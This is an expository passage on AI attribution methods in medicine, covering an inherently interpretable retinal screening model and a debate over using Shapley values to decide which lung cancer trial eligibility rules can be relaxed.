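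The 2025 reader study *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used a network that calculates local evidence for disease as part of its prediction. Its map comes directly from this calculation, which removes most of the doubt about whether the map reflects the model. The researchers first compared the highlighted regions with lesions that three ophthalmologists had marked on 65 photographs, using random boxes as a control. In a separate test, they gave the maps to doctors as decision support, which reduced screening time and improved accuracy. The study does not show that adding an IG heatmap to an ordinary network would have the same benefit.

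### Which patients may join a cancer trial

Attributions have also influenced proposals for changing medical practice. In *Evaluating Eligibility Criteria of Oncology Trials Using Real-World Data and AI*, Liu and colleagues (2021) used health records to study which rules for joining a lung cancer trial are necessary. They imitated completed trials with different sets of rules and calculated a Shapley value for each rule's effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death with the new treatment to the risk with the standard one. They took values near zero as a sign that a rule, such as a limit on a laboratory result, had no effect and that trials could relax it.

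Bilodeau and colleagues object that a Shapley value near zero does not justify this conclusion, because their theorem shows that such a value is compatible with a real effect. For example, suppose that adding rule A to a trial with no other rules raises the hazard ratio by 0.1, but adding it after rule B lowers the ratio by 0.1. A's Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is exactly 0, although A changes the ratio in both cases.

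Besides calculating Shapley values, Liu and colleagues imitated the trials with broader eligibility rules. On average, this more than doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. The result supports relaxing the chosen rules together, at least in the imitated trials, but it doesn't show that each rule had no effect. A trial designer who wants to drop just one rule would need to compare results with and without it.
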